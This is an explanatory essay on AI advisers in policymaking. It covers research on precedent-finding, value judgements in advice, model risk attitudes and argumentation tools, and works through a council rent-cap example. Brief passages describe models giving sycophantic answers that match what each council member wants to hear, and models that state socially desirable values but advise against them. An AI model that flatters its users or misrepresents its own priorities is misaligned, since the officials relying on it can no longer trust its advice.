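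Yet GPT-4 was much better than the students at solving the problems. With a hint, it solved both in all 15 trials, while 9 per cent of the students solved the factory problem and 37 per cent the training problem. Without a hint, it solved the training problem 14 times out of 15 while reporting no use of the dolphin story. It had probably learned from the text it was trained on that people who drop out can distort a result. An AI adviser's memo may therefore contain a sound recommendation next to an irrelevant precedent. The irrelevance of the precedent is not enough reason to reject the recommendation.

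### Do stronger models choose better?

For the published version, Sen and colleagues tested eight models in 512 trials. Three of them, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. With a hint, every model had perfect recall except Mistral 7B, which never used the right story. Precision among the reasoning models rose to as much as 90 per cent, above the students' 67 and 75 per cent, though only Grok 3 mini generally beat the students.

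Weaker models often made the mistake of matching words, for example by turning the doctor's "targeted beams" into "targeted training programs". Reasoning models more often made causal arguments that were coherent but wrong. Several argued that the doctor had replaced one strong beam with many weak ones, so the company should replace one course with a different course for each department. This argument does not explain why the pilot had looked so successful, but it sounds sensible, and a busy official would probably take longer to notice the mistake in it than in the match on "targeted".

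The two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart, however. In the earlier version, the researchers classed GPT-4's comparison of the compulsory course to "one-size-fits-all" radiation as a surface error, but they classed a student's very similar comparison as structural. In the published version, they treat the "one-size-fits-all" argument as a typical structural error. The claim that GPT-4 is misled by surface similarities and people by causal ones is therefore less well supported than the counts of right and wrong uses.

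The experiment has other limits as a guide to policymaking. The participants were students, not policymakers. They had six minutes and no reason to care about the result, whereas a committee's staff may have weeks. All eight models are old, and the two problems came from business. Each problem also had one correct precedent, while a real precedent usually fits only in part.

More importantly, the participants had read both stories a few minutes earlier, so recall measured whether they used a story they already had, not whether they could find one. A council analyst has to find the right case among thousands of laws and cities, some of which have published nothing in a language the analyst reads. A language model should have a large advantage in that search, but this experiment did not measure it.

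### Finding cases in history

Li and colleagues came closer to testing the search for precedents. They gave language models a description of an event and asked for a similar past event. One set of tests used 20 well-known pairs, such as Covid-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1918. A model may have memorised these pairs, so a second set used 160 events with no standard answer.

For each pair of events, GPT-4 compared the topic, background, process and result, and rated how similar they were in general terms on a scale from 1 to 4. The scoring formula rewards this abstract similarity and penalises shared words:

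Score = the sum, over the four aspects, of weight × abstract similarity × (0.35 − word overlap)

The weights are 0.5 for topic, 1 for background and 2 each for process and result. An aspect scores zero if its word overlap exceeds 0.35. If two events get a 3 for process and the overlap is 0.10, process adds 2 × 3 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 1.5 to the score. With an overlap of 0.30, it adds only 0.3.

The penalty stops a model from scoring well by naming another event in the same country with the same people. It suits a search for surprising comparisons better than a search for precedents. A rent cap in the next city might be the most useful precedent for the council's bill, but it would score badly because the two share many words. Li and colleagues found that the formula agreed fairly well with human rankings (a correlation of about 0.7), but they chose its weights using the same rankings, so the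 true agreement may be lower.

The best method had the model propose five candidates, check in Wikipedia that each had really happened, and then choose one or start again. With GPT-3.5 it scored 3.93 out of a possible 7.7 on the 160 events, against 3.69 for just asking for an answer. Three annotators from a history department also ranked this method first. But the model usually chose from its first list, much as the politicians do, and started again in only about 10 per cent of cases.

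The way an event is described can change which precedent a model picks. The model compared the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 to the storming of the Bastille when Li and colleagues described it as a protest in defence of democracy, and to the Reichstag fire when they described it as an assault on the rule of law. Wording did not always change the answer, as two opposing descriptions of Edward Snowden's leaks both led to the Pentagon Papers. Still, a council member who describes the rent cap as "protection for families" may get different precedents from one who calls it "price control", and each may take the answer as independent support.

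Li and colleagues judged only which event the model chose and did not assess its reasons. For a committee, the reasons matter more.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models are much better at historical research. The historian Benjamin Breen tried GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on unsolved problems in the history of science. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, expects historians working with such models to make many advances, which he says was not true a year earlier. He thinks the models do best when the sources are digitised and answers can be proved right or wrong. The text of one city's rent law meets both conditions, but a claim that the law would have the same effects in another city can't be proved in this way.

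A model may also find the decisive difference between past and present and then ignore it. The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months during 2025, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year at 95 per cent, but none came. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to meet an October deadline, which left no reason for another amendment. The agent had noted both the deadline and the possibility that the overhaul had reduced the need for more changes, but it dismissed a pause because that would break the pattern.

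In another case, the agent gave New York's 2025 mayoral election a 25 per cent chance of reaching 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election there had reached that number since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. Unlike the earlier elections, this one was competitive. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts made by AI, picked these examples from the agent's failures, so they do not show how often the agent makes this error. The company says it sees this error more often than the opposite one. A council should ask what caused any regular pattern and whether that cause is still there.

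Precedents can also influence a model in unexpected ways. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how models judge requests under written rules when shown similar past cases. When the past cases came without their outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside strong cases. Staff who use document retrieval should ask the same question with and without the precedents to see how much the answer changes.

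Comparisons between distant subjects remain difficult. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark that tests people and language models on such comparisons, introduces a method that solves some tasks the models miss when asked directly, but leaves substantial room for improvement. A council studying rent control might look at price caps on energy or bus fares, but it will rarely need a more distant comparison.

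### Should AI propose and people screen?

Sen and colleagues suggest having the model produce many candidate precedents and having people reject those whose causes do not fit. They argue mainly that acting on a false precedent often does more harm than missing a good one. A false precedent can lead to a policy that is hard to reverse, whereas a missed one may go unnoticed, and a colleague may still think of it. They would accept more false leads in a fast-moving crisis, where missing the right case may be the greater danger.

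The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment gives it only limited support because no student screened a model's proposals. Sen and colleagues propose studying this next, and mention the risk of automation bias. Students may be more sceptical of a precedent they think of themselves than of one a model presents with a long, confident explanation.

The students' precision would also fall if most of the proposals were bad. In the experiment, each story was right about half the time. Suppose instead that an AI adviser proposes 20 precedents for the rent cap and only four are valid. If staff accepted 39 per cent of the valid ones and 13 per cent of the others, as the students did with the dolphin story, they would accept between one and two valid precedents and about two invalid ones. Precision would drop from 75 to about 43 per cent, and staff would have rejected most of the valid precedents.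 Staff with more time and a checklist would probably do better, but a longer list is not always an improvement.

Models can also help with the screening, and people with the search. In Li and colleagues' tests, stronger models such as GPT-4 chose clearly better than chance from their own lists of candidates. Sen and colleagues mention an alternative in which people and models look for precedents separately and then compare results, which would keep people in practice. This seems better for an important bill, because an analyst who has already written down three cases is less likely to accept the model's first suggestion.

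### Testing a precedent for the rent cap

Suppose the council's AI adviser warns that the rent cap will sharply reduce construction, and cites Northport, a city that capped rent increases at 3 per cent, as the bill would. Builders there started 40 per cent fewer flats the next year. The committee's staff could test the precedent in five steps.

1. Write down how the bill is supposed to cause the effect, before reading more about Northport. Here, builders would expect lower rents from new flats, so fewer projects would be profitable and builders would start fewer of them.
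2. List the conditions that this chain needs. The cap must apply to new flats, or builders must fear that it soon will. Rents must also be rising by more than 3 per cent a year, since otherwise the cap changes nothing.
3. Check each condition in Northport's law and statistics, using the original documents and not the adviser's summary.
4. Look for other causes of the fall, and for cities with a similar cap where construction did not fall. Staff should ask the adviser for these in a separate conversation that does not mention Northport.
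5. Decide which part of the lesson carries over, and record the reason.

The comparison might look like this:

| Condition | Northport | The council's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cap applies to new flats | Yes | No, only to flats built before 2020 |
| Builders fear a wider cap later | Not relevant | Unknown |
| Rents rising faster than the cap | Yes, 6% a year | Yes, 5% a year |
| Another cause of less building | Interest rates doubled that year | Rates are stable |

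The shared figure of 3 per cent is a surface similarity. The bill exempts new flats, so the main cause is missing, and interest rates may explain much of Northport's fall anyway. Staff should therefore not use the 40 per cent as a forecast. But the second row is still unresolved. If the council has broken such an exemption before, builders may not trust this one, and staff could ask several of them before the vote whether they do.

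Northport may still be a good precedent for how landlords might avoid the cap. If its landlords turned older flats into holiday lets to escape the cap, landlords in the council's city could do the same, since both caps cover older flats and rents are rising faster than 3 per cent in both cities. Staff would then need to check whether the law in the council's city allows such conversions.

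## Can value judgements be separated from factual advice?

An adviser can keep most value judgements out of a narrow factual answer, such as the probability that builders will start fewer than 800 flats next year. This is much harder with a warning, a list of options or a one-page summary, which are what a busy committee usually wants. Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning and which effects belong in the summary. If the committee doesn't, its adviser will, and the committee may not notice.

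### Elected people choose, advisers inform

Elected officials usually choose the goals, while advisers report the facts and suggest ways to reach them. This division leaves priorities to people whom voters can remove from office, which they can't do with an economist or a language model. It also lets political opponents use the same adviser. Two council members who disagree about a rent cap could still accept the same estimate of how many fewer flats would be built in the city because of it.

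In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government on this basis. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. People would bet on how high it would be if a proposed policy were passed and how high if it were rejected, and bets on the condition that did not occur would be void. If market prices clearly implied higher welfare with the policy, it would become law. Hanson's slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as combining values and information, and says he would change only how it handles information. He argues that bettors who know little lose money and stop, and he cites markets that consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales.

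In Hanson's system, an AI adviser could supply the forecasts instead of a betting market, since the better models now roughly match one on short-term questions. The representatives would still need a single measure of welfare. Hanson thinks national income may be good enough, and that they could improve on it by including happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. They would then have to agree, for example, on how much extra inequality an extra week of holiday is worth. Politicians often pass a bill because they can agree on it without agreeing on the reasons, and Hanson's system would make that harder.

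Someone would also have to decide how large a margin counts as "clearly". And the two estimates may not isolate the policy's effect. If the council would adopt a rent cap only when rents were already rising fast, the bets on "cap" and "no cap" would be about different housing markets.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke proposes a more modest ideal, the "honest broker of policy alternatives", who clarifies or expands the options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Pielke compares this to travel websites, which "tell us what we could do, not what we should do". An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. Pielke doesn't object to open advocacy but warns against "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding.

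A travel website has to put one flight at the top of the page. If it sorts by price, passengers who would pay more for a shorter journey may never scroll down to the flight they want. Pielke thinks it is very difficult for one person to be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, so he prefers committees. A single language model has the same problem, even if it can write in many voices. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, explains that brokers and advocates both accept that facts and values mix, so Pielke's ideal does not require facts to be free of values.

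### How the cost of error affects advice

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known objection to cleanly separating value judgements from factual advice in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

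Suppose an adviser must decide whether to warn the council about a housing shortage, and p is the probability of a shortage. A warning will turn out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × the cost of a miss, on average. The adviser should warn when silence costs more, which happens when:

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

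The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The table applies this rule to a forecast of 30 per cent.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Warn above | Advice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Warn |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Don't warn |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | Don't warn |

The same forecast therefore leads to different advice. An accountant can estimate some of the costs, such as the price of emergency housing that goes unused, but weighing that money against a family's winter in a hostel is a value judgement.

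*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Nonepistemic Values*, a philosophy paper, uses signal detection theory, which studies how to tell a real signal from noise, and points out that a sensible standard of evidence depends on facts as well as values, including how common the problem is. Suppose permit applications drop before 80 per cent of shortages, but also in 10 per cent of other years. If shortages happen in one year out of five, a drop means a 67 per cent chance of a shortage. If they happen in one year out of a hundred, the chance is only about 7 per cent, which is too low for a warning even when missing a shortage is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

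The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same problem in earlier stages of research. Her examples come from tests of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers count a difference between exposed and unexposed animals as real only if it passes a test of statistical significance. A stricter test produces fewer false positives, and so fewer needless rules for industry, but it misses more real dangers. To reduce both kinds of error, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

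An official who reads only the conclusion will not see this choice. An AI adviser that reads forty housing studies and leaves out the ten with the weakest methods makes a similar choice. Douglas does not think values can replace evidence, though, so wanting the rent cap to work is no reason to believe that it will.

### Could advisers just report probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities. Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Because the hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine, a scientist who had to decide whether to accept it would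 not know which consequences of error to consider.

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and could be wrong about that too. He was right, but the uncertainty often hardly matters. If the adviser hesitates between 30 and 32 per cent and the council's threshold is 10 per cent, the advice will be the same. The uncertainty matters more if equally reasonable methods give 5 and 40 per cent.

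Douglas objects that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that many risky choices never reach the public officials who are supposed to weigh them. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that reporting uncertainty can keep values out when the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. A forecast of next year's building permits may come close to meeting these conditions, but a forecast of how a rent cap will change the city over ten years does not.

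Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, reports likelihoods in standard phrases and, as Dethier (2023) explains, often adds how confident it is in them. It can have high confidence that a quantity is "likely" to lie within a certain range. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so a scientist whose estimate is close to 66 has to decide whether to use the word. An adviser can avoid this particular problem by giving the number, but a council may then ask whether 64 per cent is high.

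### The thresholds that models already have

Language models also turn risks into advice, and they seem to have their own thresholds for how much risk is acceptable. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, participants rated the risk, then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold. This let the researchers compare how different models acted when they rated the risk the same.

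Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent and almost always chose the same action at a similar level of perceived risk. The models' attitudes to risk covered a narrower range than people's.

None of the tasks involved policy, and newer models may have different attitudes. But the result suggests that two models could both estimate a 30 per cent chance of a shortage and still give the council opposite advice. A council member who switched models might think the evidence had changed.

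Models are less consistent when they have to work out the risk from a messy case. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether models could rank households for help with homelessness, and found that their decisions were inconsistent without explicit information about risk. Their rankings followed none of the established principles for setting priorities, and had almost no correlation or a negative one with official scores. They were also worse than those scores at predicting who received help. A council that gives its adviser an explicit risk estimate will probably get more consistent advice, but it still needs to find out what level of risk the model treats as acceptable.

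### Options, indicators, discount rates and summaries

Even when no one is weighing errors, values enter through the choice of which policies to compare. The rent cap looks different when a memo compares it only with doing nothing than when the memo also includes a subsidy for builders. The choice of indicator matters just as much. Most of the studies that Kholodilin counted found lower rents in controlled housing and higher rents in uncontrolled housing. An adviser who reports only one of these findings will make rent control look like either a success or a failure, without getting any fact wrong.

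The value judgement in a discount rate is easier to overlook, because the rate looks like a technical detail. A discount rate sets how much less a future cost counts than the same cost today. Suppose the rent cap is worth £50 million to tenants now and will cost the city £100 million in lost housing in 20 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the future loss counts as £82 million, so the cap does more harm than good. At 5 per cent, the loss counts as £38 million, and the cap does more good than harm. The break-even rate is about 3.5 per cent. Returns on investment can inform the choice of rate, but the choice also depends on how much the council should care about people who will need a flat in 20 years.

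A summary can favour one side through the order of its claims alone. "The cap would protect 40,000 households but reduce construction by 5 per cent" leaves a different impression from the same sentence with its halves reversed. Software that labels claims as empirical, predictive or normative would label neither version normative. A model's assessment of the evidence can also change with the audience named in the prompt.

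Some of these preferences do not match party lines. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four tended to favour housing and youth employment over pensions and health care. The paper attributes this to the training text, because public debate covers the housing crisis far more than contributory pensions. That is plausible, but the models could also be similar because their developers adjusted them to human preferences in similar ways. A council that checked its adviser only for left-wing or right-wing bias would probably miss this preference.

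### Models and local experts on homelessness

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices of homelessness policy with those of people who know the cities concerned in *What Would an LLM Do?*. They built 170 scenarios: 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, and ten without a named city. In each, a non-profit organisation had to choose among four policies. The researchers and local experts wrote the first scenario, and GPT-4.1 generated the rest for people to review.

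Each policy had labels showing which of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central human capabilities it would restore in a homeless person's life. These include bodily health, "practical reason" (being able to plan one's own life) and "affiliation" (belonging with others and being treated with dignity).

Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten local scenarios and the ten general ones. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's first choice matched an expert's, and how often the experts matched each other.

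| Scenarios | GPT-4.1 and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| No named city | 20–60% | 33% |

Choosing at random among four policies would produce a match 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 did clearly better than chance in the local scenarios, and agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. But the two South Bend experts shared a first choice in only two of ten scenarios, so agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other is not a very demanding test.

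When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger, while the experts put more weight on skills, participation and belonging. In one South Bend scenario about people living in their cars, GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park where they could sleep safely, but the expert preferred grants for converting buildings into housing so that they could move into stable rooms.

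Le Coz and colleagues suggest that the models may reflect how people write about homelessness in the countries that dominate the training text. They think the experts paid more attention to local causes of exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa. Asking four other models to consider the local context brought their choices in Johannesburg closer to the main expert's, so some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompt.

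The difference between GPT-4.1 and the experts may reflect different factual beliefs rather than different values. The South Bend expert may have known of empty buildings that would be cheap to convert, or thought that a car park would never get planning permission. A ranking combines forecasts with priorities, and this study did not measure them separately. The experts' choices are not the right answers either, since someone sleeping in a car in January might well prefer GPT-4.1's.

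The researchers also simulated the effects of GPT-4.1's and the expert's choices in three Barcelona scenarios where the two disagreed. The simulation modelled 80 homeless people over two months and measured how well each policy met their needs. GPT-4.1's choices did slightly better overall, but such a short simulation may have favoured policies that protect people quickly over those meant to change their lives over years. The result also depends on the predictions of another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour.

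GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and six experts cannot represent their profession. The study is still useful because it examines priorities as well as how often the model and the experts agree. An adviser can match local experts on half of cases and differ from them in a consistent direction on the rest.

### Making the values visible

If an adviser's values cannot be removed, the council can still supply its own, most simply by stating a threshold. For example, it could ask for a warning whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds 10 per cent. The adviser then has to estimate only the probability, although a poorly calibrated estimate could still fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

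Asking a model for its own threshold is less reliable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that models may state socially desirable values and then give advice that does not follow them. Staff could test this by describing the same case in separate conversations, with the forecast set at 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. If the model gives no warning at 20 per cent but warns at 40, its advice implies that a miss is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever its stated priorities.

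Choosing among several policies usually requires weighting several goals. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. Suppose an adviser scores three options for the council from 0 to 10 on two goals:

| Option | Protects tenants | Adds homes | Score, tenants 80% | Score, equal weights | Score, tenants 20% |
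|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all flats | 9 | 3 | **7.8** | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Cap on older flats only | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| Subsidy for builders | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | **7.6** |

Each option ranks first under one of the weightings. The council does not need to agree on an exact weight, because the cap on older flats ranks first whenever protecting tenants counts for between 37.5 and 60 per cent. Members could vote for the cap even if one would give tenant protection 40 per cent and another 55.

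*Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025) tried something similar with climate and sustainability policies. GPT-4 scored each policy on several criteria, and a standard formula turned the scores into a ranking. The ranking roughly agreed with the researchers' own assessment, and they consider GPT-4's scores a credible starting point for deliberation. But the scores can contain value judgements too. For example, giving the cap on older flats a 7 for protecting tenants requires deciding how much tenants in new flats matter.

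A system could also ask users about their values as it goes along, but it would still have to choose which evidence to show them. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, imagine an assistant that offers a choice of beach holidays in Dubai or Miami, asks why the user prefers Miami, and learns that the user objects to labour practices in Dubai. In a more political example, a user argues for banning abortion, and the assistant ends by linking to studies which found that giving women the choice reduces poverty. An opponent of abortion might fairly ask what other consequences the assistant had looked up.

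Advisers can also hedge, for instance by saying that construction will fall by 5 per cent if local builders respond as builders elsewhere did. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends this when the unhedged claim would rest on standards that many people do not share. But hedges can make advice useless. If the memo does not say whether local builders would respond the same way, the council has to guess the answer to the question it asked.

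### Language models as advisers to assemblies

Democratic procedure might also deal with an adviser's values without anyone having to list them. The philosopher Petr Špecián (2024) makes this argument in *Machine Advisors*, which proposes giving assemblies language models in place of human experts. Experts are scarce, and they often struggle to explain themselves to outsiders or to go beyond their own field. A model has no career to protect, and a member can question it at any hour, in ordinary language, and ask it to connect the law with the economics.

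Špecián does not think models are neutral. He worries less about invented facts than about "value imposition", in which the companies that build the models impose their values on an assembly whose job is to settle questions of value. But human experts have biases too, and assemblies already have ways of coping with them. In debate, members must give reasons for what they propose, which can expose a hidden assumption or an invented fact. Špecián expects the errors that survive debate to be mostly random and to differ between members, so that they tend to cancel out when members vote.

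The last step depends heavily on the members' errors being independent. Suppose each of the council's 15 members has a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether the cap will reduce construction. The majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if they all follow one model with 70 per cent accuracy. Even if only eight members follow the same wrong advice, they can outvote the other seven.

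Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. In the homelessness study, five of the six models chose the same policy in about 70 to 80 per cent of scenarios. The four models in the budget study all leaned towards housing and youth employment, and Sun and colleagues found that models' attitudes to risk varied less than people's. Votes can cancel out random errors, but not a preference that all the advisers share. Debate might reveal such a preference if somebody notices it. If all 15 memos left out the subsidy for builders, perhaps nobody would mention it.

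Špecián's comparison with the present is fairer to the models. Members now often read the same expert report and attend the same hearing, so they already share the mistakes in those sources. Private conversations with a model could make members more independent, as he hopes, because each would ask different questions. But if the model is sycophantic and its answers roughly match what each member wants to hear, their opinions will stay varied without being better informed.

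He suggests further safeguards, including training members to question models, letting democratic bodies set the models' ground rules, and comparing answers from several models. Comparing answers should work better for invented facts than for values, since two models are unlikely to invent the same court case but may well share a preference for immediate safety. For selective advice he prefers dissenting opinions, an idea he takes from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk. One model would write the advice, and another would attack its assumptions and argue for a different choice. A committee that had heard only about the car park could have learned about the housing grants this way.

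Špecián offers a conceptual argument and calls for experiments that compare human and machine advisers in simulated assemblies. Language models make expertise much easier to get, so the case for using them as additional advisers is already fairly strong. The case for replacing human experts with them is weaker because it relies on errors being independent, and the errors of a few similar models would probably be less independent than those of many experts.

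### Which separations survive

The separation works best for questions with a fixed definition and a public record. People may disagree about whether a converted office counts as a flat built before 2020, but once the council has settled that, counting the flats involves few further value judgements. The separation also works fairly well for forecasts of whether a named event will happen by a given date, if the adviser has a good record on similar questions. An adviser estimating a rent cap's effects over ten years can show how the estimate changes with the method and the cities used for comparison, but it cannot honestly present one number as the neutral answer.

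Warnings and recommendations can be separated from the adviser's values only if the council supplies the thresholds or weights. Choosing the options and indicators and deciding the order of the summary involve values whoever does it, so the council should divide those choices among its members. A member who supports the cap and one who opposes it could each add an option and an indicator, and both could read the summary before it goes to the others.

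Without such steps, a political choice can be mistaken for a technical one. In *Navigating value tensions in the use of AI for policy preparation*, a thesis written with a Dutch government body, Mieras (2025) warns that AI could take the politics out of preparing policy, or help officials justify a policy that lacks support. A council can reduce this risk by voting on its threshold before it sees the forecast. Once members know that the chance of a shortage is 30 per cent, each can choose a threshold that justifies the vote they had planned.

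## How can an official or committee argue a policy through with AI?

Instead of asking an AI system for a finished answer, an official can argue with it, answer its questions, or read conflicting advice from two AI advisers. In two experiments, people who did one of these things were less likely to adopt a wrong answer than people who heard from a single adviser. However, arguing took much longer. The benefit would probably shrink with a more accurate adviser, and none of the participants was making a real policy decision.

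### How OmouAI builds an argument

OmouAI, which Vasileiou and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines a language model with a fixed calculation. The model writes and scores arguments, and the calculation works out how well the claim stands up to them. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group of citizens can agree on, OmouAI keeps every argument separate so that the user can challenge it. For the rent cap, a session would go like this:

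1. The user enters the claim "the council should cap rent increases at 3 per cent" and picks goals to measure it against, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
2. The user chooses the simulated participants, or personas. A stakeholder persona represents an affected group, an expert argues only from evidence, and a devil's advocate only attacks. The designers keep the description of each persona's values, evidence and caution short, because irrelevant details make a model worse at playing a role.
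3. For each persona, the model writes one argument that supports or attacks the claim or another argument. It can also decline if the persona has nothing to add. Every argument carries a label: empirical, predictive or normative.
4. The model gives the argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before anyone replies to it, based on the persona's evidence or values.
5. The user replies in ordinary language. The system restates the reply as an argument and suggests what it supports or attacks, and the user confirms or changes that link. The user's stated confidence, on a five-level scale, determines the base score.
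6. The system calculates the strength of every argument, the claim and each goal. The cap might do well on housing and badly on jobs.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the idea behind such systems, divides the work between people and AI according to what each does well. People set the goals and values, and the AI system connects many claims to the evidence. Each argument should also point to its source text so that a user can check for fabrication.

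### Calculating the verdict

Users of OmouAI can choose among several calculation rules. One is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, developed for comparing options in fields such as engineering design. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate its formulas. The rule first combines the arguments on each side. Two attackers with strengths a and b have a combined strength of:

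a + b − a × b

A third attacker combines with that result in the same way, and supporters follow the same rule. Each extra argument brings the total closer to 1 but never past it. The rule then moves the claim away from its base score, towards whichever side is stronger:

- If the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters, the claim's strength is base score − base score × (attackers − supporters).
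- If the supporters are stronger, it is base score + (1 − base score) × (supporters − attackers).

In OmouAI the claim starts at 0.5, which is neutral. Suppose the personas have produced three arguments about the rent cap:

| Argument | Type | Effect on the claim | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap would let more tenants stay in their homes | Predictive | Supports | 0.7 |
| The council should not make small landlords pay for a housing shortage | Normative | Attacks | 0.6 |
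| Most rents in the city already rise by less than 3 per cent a year | Empirical | Attacks | 0.4 |

The attackers' combined strength is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. This is 0.06 more than the supporter's, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47.

Suppose the user points out that the figure on rents leaves out everyone who signed a new lease this year, and this reply scores 0.5. The empirical attacker drops from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the claim rises to 0.51. If the user doesn't reply but the normative attacker scores 0.8 instead of 0.6, the claim falls to 0.41.

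| Situation | Supporter | Attackers combined | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| User rebuts the empirical attacker | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Normative attacker scores 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The calculation shows how much each disagreement matters. With the original arguments, the claim would stand at exactly 0.5 if the objection about small landlords scored 0.5. Council members could then discuss whether that objection deserves more or less weight. A member who changed the weight would be changing a value judgement openly, whereas in a written memo the same change could be hidden in the choice of an adjective.

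The result is not a probability, so 0.47 does not mean the cap has a 47 per cent chance of working. A slightly different base score could account for the difference between 0.47 and 0.51, so that difference is not a good reason to change a vote.

### What the calculation leaves to the model

The arithmetic is exact, but most of the numbers that go into it are a language model's judgements. Vasileiou and colleagues do not report testing how closely OmouAI's scores match those of experts. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that one extreme score can dominate the result and that inflated scores make strong and weak arguments hard to tell apart. The system's designers tell the model to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

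The model also determines which arguments count as separate. Suppose it added "fewer families would have to move" to the rent-cap example as a second supporter, also with a score of 0.7. Although this nearly repeats the first supporter, it would raise the combined support to 0.91 and the claim from 0.47 to about 0.58. Repeating a point would therefore help the cap more than rebutting the factual objection did. OmouAI shows the model a claim's existing arguments before it writes another, which should reduce repetition, but the user still needs to check for it.

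Missing arguments are harder to notice. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and language models on the same public debates, and found some main arguments only in the people's essays and others only in the models'. A simulated landlord may leave out an argument that real landlords often make. The committee could ask a few real landlords and tenants to read the graph and add what is missing.

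The choice of calculation rule also affects the scores. Rago and colleagues compared DF-QuAD with an older rule on a debate about who should control a dining room's ventilation. The option of letting the users control it scored 0.95 until someone objected that careless users could waste energy. The objection lowered the score to 0.675 under the older rule and to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. They consider the larger drop disproportionate for engineering design but possibly suitable for public debate online. OmouAI users can switch rules during a session, so a committee should choose one before it sees any results.

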